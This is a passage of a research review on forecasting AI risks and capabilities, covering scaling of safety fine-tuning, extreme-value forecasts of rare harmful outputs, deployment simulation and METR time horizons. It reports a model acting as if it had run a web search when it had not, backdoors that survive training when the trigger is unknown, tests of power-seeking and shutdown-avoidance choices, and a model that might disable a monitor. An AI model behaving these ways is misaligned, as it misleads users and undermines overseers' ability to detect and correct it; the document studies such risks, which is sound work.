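The second study produced the Qwen2.5 exponents mentioned in the first section. Canale used the same training procedure at every size, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered questions with two options, and the training adjusted a small add-on while leaving the original weights alone. The backdoor test, in which Canale planted a hidden trigger and then tried to remove it, covered five sizes up to 14 billion parameters. The intervals below are wide enough to hold for all the analyses at once:

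| Risk | Target | Exponent for compute | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | At most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Below 1 |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | At most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Below 1 |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with the user's view at most 55% of the time | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | At most 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
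| Backdoor, trigger unknown | At most 10% | No estimate | None | Undetermined |

Averaging hides the risk that has no scaling exponent, which is a backdoor that training tries to remove without the trigger. When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. A planner who added up the measurable risks would leave this one out, because a model that never reaches the removal target has no finite number of examples to include in the sum.

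The sycophancy result shows how much can depend on one training run. The first run at 72 billion parameters needed 2,048 to 4,096 examples, far more than the trend predicted, so the number needed appeared to rise steeply at the largest model size. Canale then added two more runs at that size, which needed only 128 to 256 examples each. With all three runs included, the estimated exponent is 0.83, but its true value is still undetermined.

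Both exponents below 1 are uncertain. The curves bend upward, as they would for a mixture of power laws. Using only models with at least 3 billion parameters raises the exponent for dispositions from 0.48 to 0.71, and a curved fit gives a local slope of 0.99 at 72 billion parameters (interval 0.63 to 1.33). But the bend could also come from the smallest model, which lost general ability during the training and met these two targets in only one of six runs. Its high measured value lowers the slope at the small end.

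The low exponent for false answers depends heavily on the choice of target. Before any correction, the share of false answers fell from 53 percent in the smallest model to 12 percent in the largest, so the largest started close to the 10 percent target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, both measured in the same way.

A risk can also become more common at a different rate than it becomes harder to correct. The uncorrected models agreed with the user's view 61 percent of the time at the smallest size and 96 percent at the largest. If the same number of examples corrected this at every size, the compute needed would still grow only in proportion to model size.

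The framework's sum may overstate the total effort, because correcting one problem can partly correct another. Training against false answers lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training against risky dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14.

In a repeat on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, both exponents were again below 1, at −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for dispositions. The result for dispositions depended on the smallest model. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20. Canale tested one training method per risk, didn't count the resources needed to find failures, and makes no claim about the exponents of frontier models.

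### Small tests and large deployments

An average over queries can hide a large risk even when the model never changes, because developers test far fewer queries than users send. If each query independently has a probability p of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 1 in 100,000:

| Number of queries | Chance of at least one failure |
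|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

If a model fails in 1 of every 100,000 uses on average, a developer who runs 1,000 tests will almost certainly see no failures, even though a million uses would produce about 10 on average. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, zero failures in 1,000 tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

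This calculation gives every query the same risk, but real queries vary enormously in risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a response to it shows the behavior being studied. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so a query it refuses at first may elicit the behavior on the hundredth attempt.

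*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much testing one answer per query can miss. The researchers gave five open models 313 harmful requests, with no special wording to get around the models' training. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 18 percent.

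If elicitation probabilities vary widely, the largest one can determine the risk of a whole deployment. Suppose that among 100,000 queries, one has an elicitation probability of 50 percent and the rest each have a probability of one in a billion. A test of 1,000 random queries will miss the dangerous one 99 times in 100. The developer would then measure an average of one in a billion and forecast a 0.01 percent chance of any failure in the full set, when the true chance is 50 percent.

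### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues try to predict this largest value from a test too small to contain it. Their method uses the way the highest elicitation probabilities in the test rise with the number of queries:

1. Draw a sample of test queries and estimate each one's elicitation probability, p.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Higher probabilities give higher scores, and the score has no upper or lower limit.
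3. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Assume that for high scores ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, which is a straight line with a negative slope a.
4. Fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.
5. In a deployment with n queries, the worst one should be near the level that only 1 query in n exceeds. Set S = 1/n and solve for the score: ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back into a probability, p_n = e^(−e^(−ψ_n)).

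The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums. For many distributions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line in step 3. The theory doesn't guarantee that elicitation probabilities follow the Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues justify expecting it by a loose analogy with the scaling of pretraining loss, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

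The method amounts to assuming that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by a constant factor. Suppose a line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries puts the level that 1 query in 100 exceeds at 0.0001 percent, and the level that 1 in 1,000 exceeds at 0.01 percent. Between them, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 2/3. Repeating that factor gives the forecast:

| Number of queries | −ln p of the worst query | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
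|---|---|---|
| 100 (within the test) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (within the test) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The forecast is sensitive to the fitted slope. If the true factor were 0.8, the worst of a million queries would have an elicitation probability of 0.9 percent instead of 6.5 percent. With only ten scores to fit, such errors are hard to avoid.

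### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each one, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and tried to forecast three quantities for much larger sets:

- **Worst-query risk:** the highest elicitation probability in the deployment.
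- **Behavior frequency:** the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some cutoff.
- **Aggregate risk:** the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every query once.

They compared their method with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores, and so extrapolates from typical queries as well as extreme ones. These are the mean errors in orders of magnitude, so that an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

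| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Fit to all the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The fit to the highest scores did better on all three. It also underestimated the worst-query risk, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake, only 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

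The errors are still large, with a mean of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of their forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests improved accuracy, and when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

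Most of these experiments also calculated the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular statement of how to make chlorine gas, because sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. A model can word the same information in many other ways, and Angell and colleagues criticize the method for relying on such handcrafted substitutes.

In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. The mean error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, but these forecasts extended to only 10,000 queries. When some deployment query had an elicitation probability above 50 percent but no test query did, the method predicted such a query 75 percent of the time. A planner would also need to know how often the method predicted one when none appeared.

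After testing harmful requests, the researchers turned to ordinary use. They wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On single questions, the forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When they combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well, so fitting only the extremes isn't always an advantage.

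The forecasts were modestly useful for deciding which of two models should spend a fixed budget searching for harmful queries. They picked the better model in 63 percent of 223 settings, compared with 54 percent for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

No forecast in the study reached more than about three orders of magnitude beyond its test set. People send widely used models billions of queries a day, six orders of magnitude more than a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but checking this would require generating millions or billions of queries.

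Better estimates of individual elicitation probabilities could reduce the errors. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but requires access to the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its own probability estimates in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that a small set of tasks is enough to forecast their worst result on a large one.

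### When real queries differ from tested ones

All of these forecasts assume that test queries and real queries are drawn from the same distribution. Suppose that a model fails on one in 10 million ordinary queries and one in 1,000 hostile ones. If hostile queries make up 0.1 percent of the test but 1 percent of real use, that difference alone makes the average failure rate about nine times higher in real use.

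Jones and colleagues didn't test such a shift. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but note that attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it. They suggest repeating the fit during deployment with the queries users send.

Even a harmless-looking change of wording can make a model much more likely to answer a harmful request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to make them more effective. When one request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of answering it harmfully. The estimate was 28 percent for the most effective of the 25 versions, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". Luck may have inflated that figure because it is the highest of 25 estimates, but direct sampling confirmed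 that the riskiest versions produced harmful answers sooner.

Angell and colleagues also accurately predicted the worst-query risk among 70 percent of the rephrased requests from the other 30 percent. This was an easy test, because the larger set was only about twice the size of the smaller one. They had also divided the requests at random, so nearly every request in the larger set closely resembled one in the smaller set.

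A failure probability means little without a description of the queries used to estimate it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from a mathematical distribution that anyone can reproduce, then estimate how often a model responds with extremely long or repetitive text. Their estimates changed substantially when they changed the distribution. They describe the results as controlled measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often a behavior happens in real use.

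*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of bad behavior with real use. The researchers took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write its own. They counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behavior in the new answers and later checked the counts against the new model's real conversations. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, the predictions were off by a factor of about 1.75 on average.

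The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations in the same simulation. Most of the error remained, so most of it came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the change in queries would have caused an error of at most about 2.5 times for any behavior.

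That is encouraging, but the old and new queries came from the same product only months apart. When the researchers used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the mean error rose from 1.75 to 2.44 times. They caution that their results aren't evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. The method also didn't beat the simplest forecast for GPT-5.4, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it did better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, and on 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

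Replaying conversations, like any other direct test, can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would have only about a 10 percent chance of including. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for the bias, but this can't reveal a failure that depends on a new feature if none of the old conversations would lead the model to use it.

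## Single capability indexes over time

Forecasters who want to predict dates often plot one measure of capability against the release dates of models. The best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. Nguyen and Fithian write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR's plot helped start the campaign to slow AI development.

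### From task times to a trend

Until the fall of 2026, METR used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it paid professionals to do the task against the clock and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR calculates the trend in two steps:

1. For each model, fit a logistic curve to its success rate p on tasks that take a person time t: p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).
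2. Plot h for each model against its release date, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of h. The slope gives the doubling time.

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the first equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

p-horizon = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is then 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model can run on its own. The model usually finishes much faster than a person.

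The formula can be used to calculate a horizon for any success rate, but the data support only some of these estimates. For Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon would be 20 seconds. METR estimates that measuring such a horizon properly would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The 10% horizon, which matters if an attacker can keep retrying, would be about 470 hours, but no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours.

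METR first estimated that time horizons double every 7 months, or grow about 3.3 times a year. After an update to the tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about 10 times a year, with a slowdown expected in 2026 or 2027. By May, models were so close to the limit of the task suite that METR labeled any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's newest results, published on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), they show that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. This is still growth of about 10 times a year.

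### What one horizon averages over

A model's horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons in math were similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio held for Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon in software, its horizon for visual computer use would be 7 to 18 minutes. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

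The tasks must also be ones a computer can score, and developers train models heavily on such tasks. The November update added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

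Tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is therefore a poor predictor of success on any one of them.

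Nguyen and Fithian found that the relationship between task length and difficulty isn't constant either. They reanalyzed METR's data on 26 models and let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line in the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and so look equally large on METR's plot.

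*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. Changing the scale can turn steady growth into accelerating growth without changing how models rank. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but what a doubling means is still an open question.

### Errors in the human times

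METR could not get valid human completion times for 29 percent of its tasks and used expert estimates instead. Measured times are scarcest for long tasks. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had them. In a March 2026 note on its modeling assumptions, METR calculated that 80 percent of the estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true time.

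Such errors affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time changes only if the error depends on task length. Suppose the true time is ct^g, where t is METR's figure and c and g are constants. The true horizon is then ch^g, where h is METR's horizon, and the true doubling time is METR's divided by g. If METR overestimates long tasks more than short ones, so that g is 0.9, a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 4.0.

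*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with several treatments of the human task times. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and true growth faster than METR reports.

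### How a better model can get a shorter horizon

METR's March note also shows that the logistic curve can lower a model's 50% horizon when the model does better on short tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. A steep curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so the fitting procedure chooses a shallower one, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR replaced all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

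Other reasonable changes also lowered the figure:

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As published | 11 h 59 min |
| Correcting for random errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

Almost all of the drop from removing public tasks came from a handful of machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those problems. The correction for random errors is very uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

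Even the lowest of these figures is just inside the published 95 percent interval, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. It also found that a curve with the same β for every model best predicted results on unseen tasks, which suggests that the data are too limited to estimate a separate slope for each model. That month METR also corrected an earlier mistake in the fitting procedure. This correction had a smaller effect, reducing recent 50% horizons by up to 20 percent.

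### Four curves through the same points

A forecast also depends on the shape of the curve beyond the last model. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, fitted four shapes to METR's data with a Bayesian version of item response theory, the statistical method behind many school exams. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. All four shapes fitted about equally well, but they gave very different dates for future 50% horizons:

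| Growth in ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept. 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct. 2033) |
| Power law | Jan. 2028 (May 2027 – Jan. 2029) | June 2030 (Dec. 2028 – Jan. 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov. 2027 (March 2027 – Oct. 2028) | Dec. 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

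Linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, with a doubling time of 4.3 months in this analysis. The quadratic curve speeds up, and the saturating one levels off. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon threshold with AI that can do all of a company's coding. The linear and quadratic curves reach it about two and a half years apart, and the data don't favor either curve. The intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

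Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind the time horizon, replied that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. METR had earlier found that exponential growth in the horizon fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. But when the post's author added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well. None of these smooth curves captures the faster growth that began around 2024 well. Older data can therefore rule out some extreme shapes, but can't show which of the others will hold.

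The post also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because METR calculates success on a task of typical difficulty for its length, while a user faces a random task of that length. Suppose that, at a given length, a model succeeds on 99 percent of easy tasks, 80 percent of typical ones and 30 percent of hard ones, and the three kinds are equally common. METR's method would put the model's 80% horizon at that length, but its average success rate there is only 70 percent, so its true 80% horizon is shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post calculated an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes.

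Kwa and Barry both disputed this. METR fits its curve to every attempt on every task, so hard tasks already pull the curve down, and METR never calculates a typical difficulty. Barry's separate Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent models. Barry suspected that the post's author had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for differences in difficulty, which would make tasks look more varied than they are. The author conceded that the description of METR's method was wrong, but doubted that the method measures success on random tasks either. Two careful reanalyses moved the 80% horizon in opposite directions, so it is a poor basis for a safety threshold.

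### A forecast for the end of 2026

On January 14, 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. The leading model then had a horizon of about 5 hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would reach just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth seemed to have sped up recently, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

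Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very noisy, but the model had also solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

METR's November result of about 40 hours, or a work week, is at the top of Cotra's first range and well below the revised guess. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 40 to 100 hours would take nearly five months. The comparison is rough, since METR changed its tasks in between and newer models may do better. But starting from 5 hours and doubling every four months would have given 40 hours after a year. That extrapolation matches METR's result, and the main error in January was giving too much weight to the older, slower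 trend.

Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful. A one-hour bug fix is hard to divide among several people, but most projects that take months are collections of shorter tasks. If agents become reliable at 80-hour tasks and can coordinate, they may be able to handle projects of almost any length. Their measured horizon would then rise sharply without a similar jump in what each agent can do.

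### Other capability indexes

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, without converting it into human time. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested later versions on Epoch AI's own work. The two models had the highest scores on the index, but neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

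Anthropic has its own index, and METR estimated that progress on it since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR is unsure of the cause. Epoch AI also found acceleration on three measures, but all three lean toward programming and math, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works best, so the speedup may not extend to other abilities.

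Converting one index into another adds more error. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons calculated from Epoch's index with those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. The calculated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the conversion, since METR didn't measure the calculated horizons directly, but a gap this large is a good reason to check benchmark horizons before applying them to real work.

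### From an index to a named danger

Suppose a planner wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack that would take an expert 40 hours. With Opus 4.6's values, the logistic curve gives a success rate of 1/(1 + (40/12)^0.6), or 33 percent. If the horizon grows tenfold in a year, the rate rises to 66 percent. These estimates are a useful starting point and would justify building a test for that attack now.

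But the 33 percent is an average over software tasks of that length. If most of those tasks are all or nothing, as many were for GPT-5, the attack's success rate is probably near 0 or 100 percent, and the index can't show which. The attack might also depend on a weaker skill. If it required visual computer use, with a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter and the same β, the estimate would fall to 3 to 5 percent. At the current doubling time, that gap in horizon amounts to a delay of 19 to 24 months if both skills improve at the same rate.

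A time horizon also doesn't measure what a model tends to do. A model that can finish a week of programming may or may not disable a monitor that gets in its way, and METR's success rates would be the same in both cases. Even for a pure capability, predicting an event from the index is mostly a matter of judgment. Cotra raised her guess for the horizon from 24 to more than 100 hours in seven weeks, but both times she put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year at 10 percent.

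## Methods that predict a jump before it happens

An index that averages many tasks gives little information about when a model will manage one of them, so a forecaster might extend that task's own curve instead. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and looked for the usual relationship between accuracy and loss:

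accuracy = a·e^(cL) + b

Here L is a model's loss on a fixed validation text, and a, b and c are constants. The formula closely fitted 18 of the 46 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, accuracy got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no clear trend, or rose in an S-shaped breakthrough that is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. Average performance across tasks is easier to predict. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that in 2024 Owen could predict overall performance on BIG-Bench, but not performance on individual tasks.

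Results on a task also depended on choices that look minor. Gadre's team had pretrained models on several collections of text, including C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models looked better when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, but the C4 models looked better when they measured it on computer code. Lourie and colleagues also compared results on ten tasks with those from a second study. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, accuracy changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. BoolQ showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the 28 failures may have similar causes, and the paper gives no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so the 39 percent figure is rough.

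Poor tuning can also hide a trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. No law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but one appeared with 64 and was accurate with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a forecaster who tunes small models casually may see irregularities unrelated to scale.

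Models with equal loss and the same pretraining data tend to have similar capabilities, which the same study calls *perplexity-capability correspondence*. According to the study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that this holds even when training settings and tokenizers differ. Forecasters can therefore use checkpoints from one training run in place of many separate models. They can also predict loss from scale, and then the ability from loss. But the correspondence doesn't give the loss at which a new ability will begin.

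To estimate that loss in advance, a forecaster needs a signal that the ordinary score lacks. Forecasters using Slice-and-Sandwich look for one in groups of easy and hard questions. Extreme-value forecasts use a test's riskiest queries, but they predict the behavior of an existing model. Other methods find a signal by fine-tuning small models, studying past training runs, or looking inside the network.

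### Fine-tuning small models on the task

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it moves the threshold for an ability toward weaker models, and that more examples move it further. Their method uses this shift to estimate where the threshold lies without fine-tuning:

1. Save checkpoints while pretraining a small model, and record the loss L of each one.
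2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different numbers of examples, D, and test them on the task.
3. Fit performance = A·max(E(D) − L, 0) + B. B is the score of a model that guesses, A is the rate of improvement, and E(D) is the loss at which improvement begins.
4. Let E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants fitted at the same time.
5. Reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. E(D) is then the predicted threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

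The researchers fitted this "emergence law" to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then held back the stronger checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. The first model past the threshold used 4.3 times as much compute as the earliest successful forecast on MMLU, 3.9 times as much on GSM8K, and only about twice as much on the other two tests. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

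An error of 0.1 in the loss can be large in practice. Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of programming problems. Even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16 percent of them. They predicted that improvement would begin at a loss about 0.15 lower than that model's, which they estimated would require 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction. If a drop of 0.15 requires a model 4.6 times larger, an error of 0.1 corresponds to roughly a threefold error in size, which is close to the best lead the method achieved. Many errors in the four main tests were much smaller than 0.1.

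Berti and colleagues consider the fourfold range the main limitation. They add that nobody knows whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up its development. The method also needs training examples. A safety team could collect examples of malicious code, but it is less clear what examples would teach a model to deceive its overseers as a future model might.

### Hints that lift scores above zero

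Part of a solution can have the same effect as fine-tuning. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models hints of varying size and found that accuracy rose smoothly with the hint, even in models that scored near zero without one. A larger hint acted much like a larger model. In its simplest form, their law is

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₁ log10(C) + β₂H + β₃

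where C is training compute, H is the size of the hint, and the β terms are fitted constants. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. For example, suppose z = 1.5(log10(C) − 24) + 6H, where H is the share of the solution that the model sees:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 50% |
| 10^21 | 1.1% | 18% | 82% |
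| 10^22 | 4.7% | 50% | 95% |
| 10^23 | 18% | 82% | 99% |

A forecaster with only the two smallest models would learn almost nothing from the scores without hints. The scores with hints show that a tenfold increase in compute helps a model as much as seeing another quarter of the solution. The smallest model scores 18 percent when it sees three-quarters of the solution, so a model with 1,000 times the compute should score 18 percent with no hint.

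In the study's best case, van Adrichem and colleagues used a stronger teacher model that had the solution to influence each token the weaker model generated. From models with at most 10^20 FLOPs, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model with 10^23 FLOPs to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 percent. An ordinary curve's prediction was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when fitted to models with up to 10^22 FLOPs. Across several model families and tests, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

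This range is much longer than fourfold, but the main comparison leaves out tests on which every model in a family scored zero, which the researchers regard as trivial to predict. A forecaster wouldn't know in advance that the scores would stay at zero, though, and these are the cases in which the method could raise a false alarm. Accuracy also depended on repeated training runs: with one run at most compute levels instead of three, the mean error for the teacher method rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method also needs a correct solution to every problem, so it is better suited to predicting performance in mathematics than misbehavior.

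Testers can also measure very low success rates directly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes PassUntil, which measures these rates well enough to predict a larger model's success from the results of small models. It samples answers to each question until one is right, so a question that a model solves once in 100,000 attempts takes about 100,000 samples.

Coding agents need a different approach, because a base model, fresh from pretraining, often can't operate the tools at all. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) replayed stronger agents' successful work to find the first edit after which the code passed its tests. They gave each base model everything before that edit, then measured the probability it assigned to the edit, whether it could pick the edit from a list, and whether it could write a working one in 16 tries.

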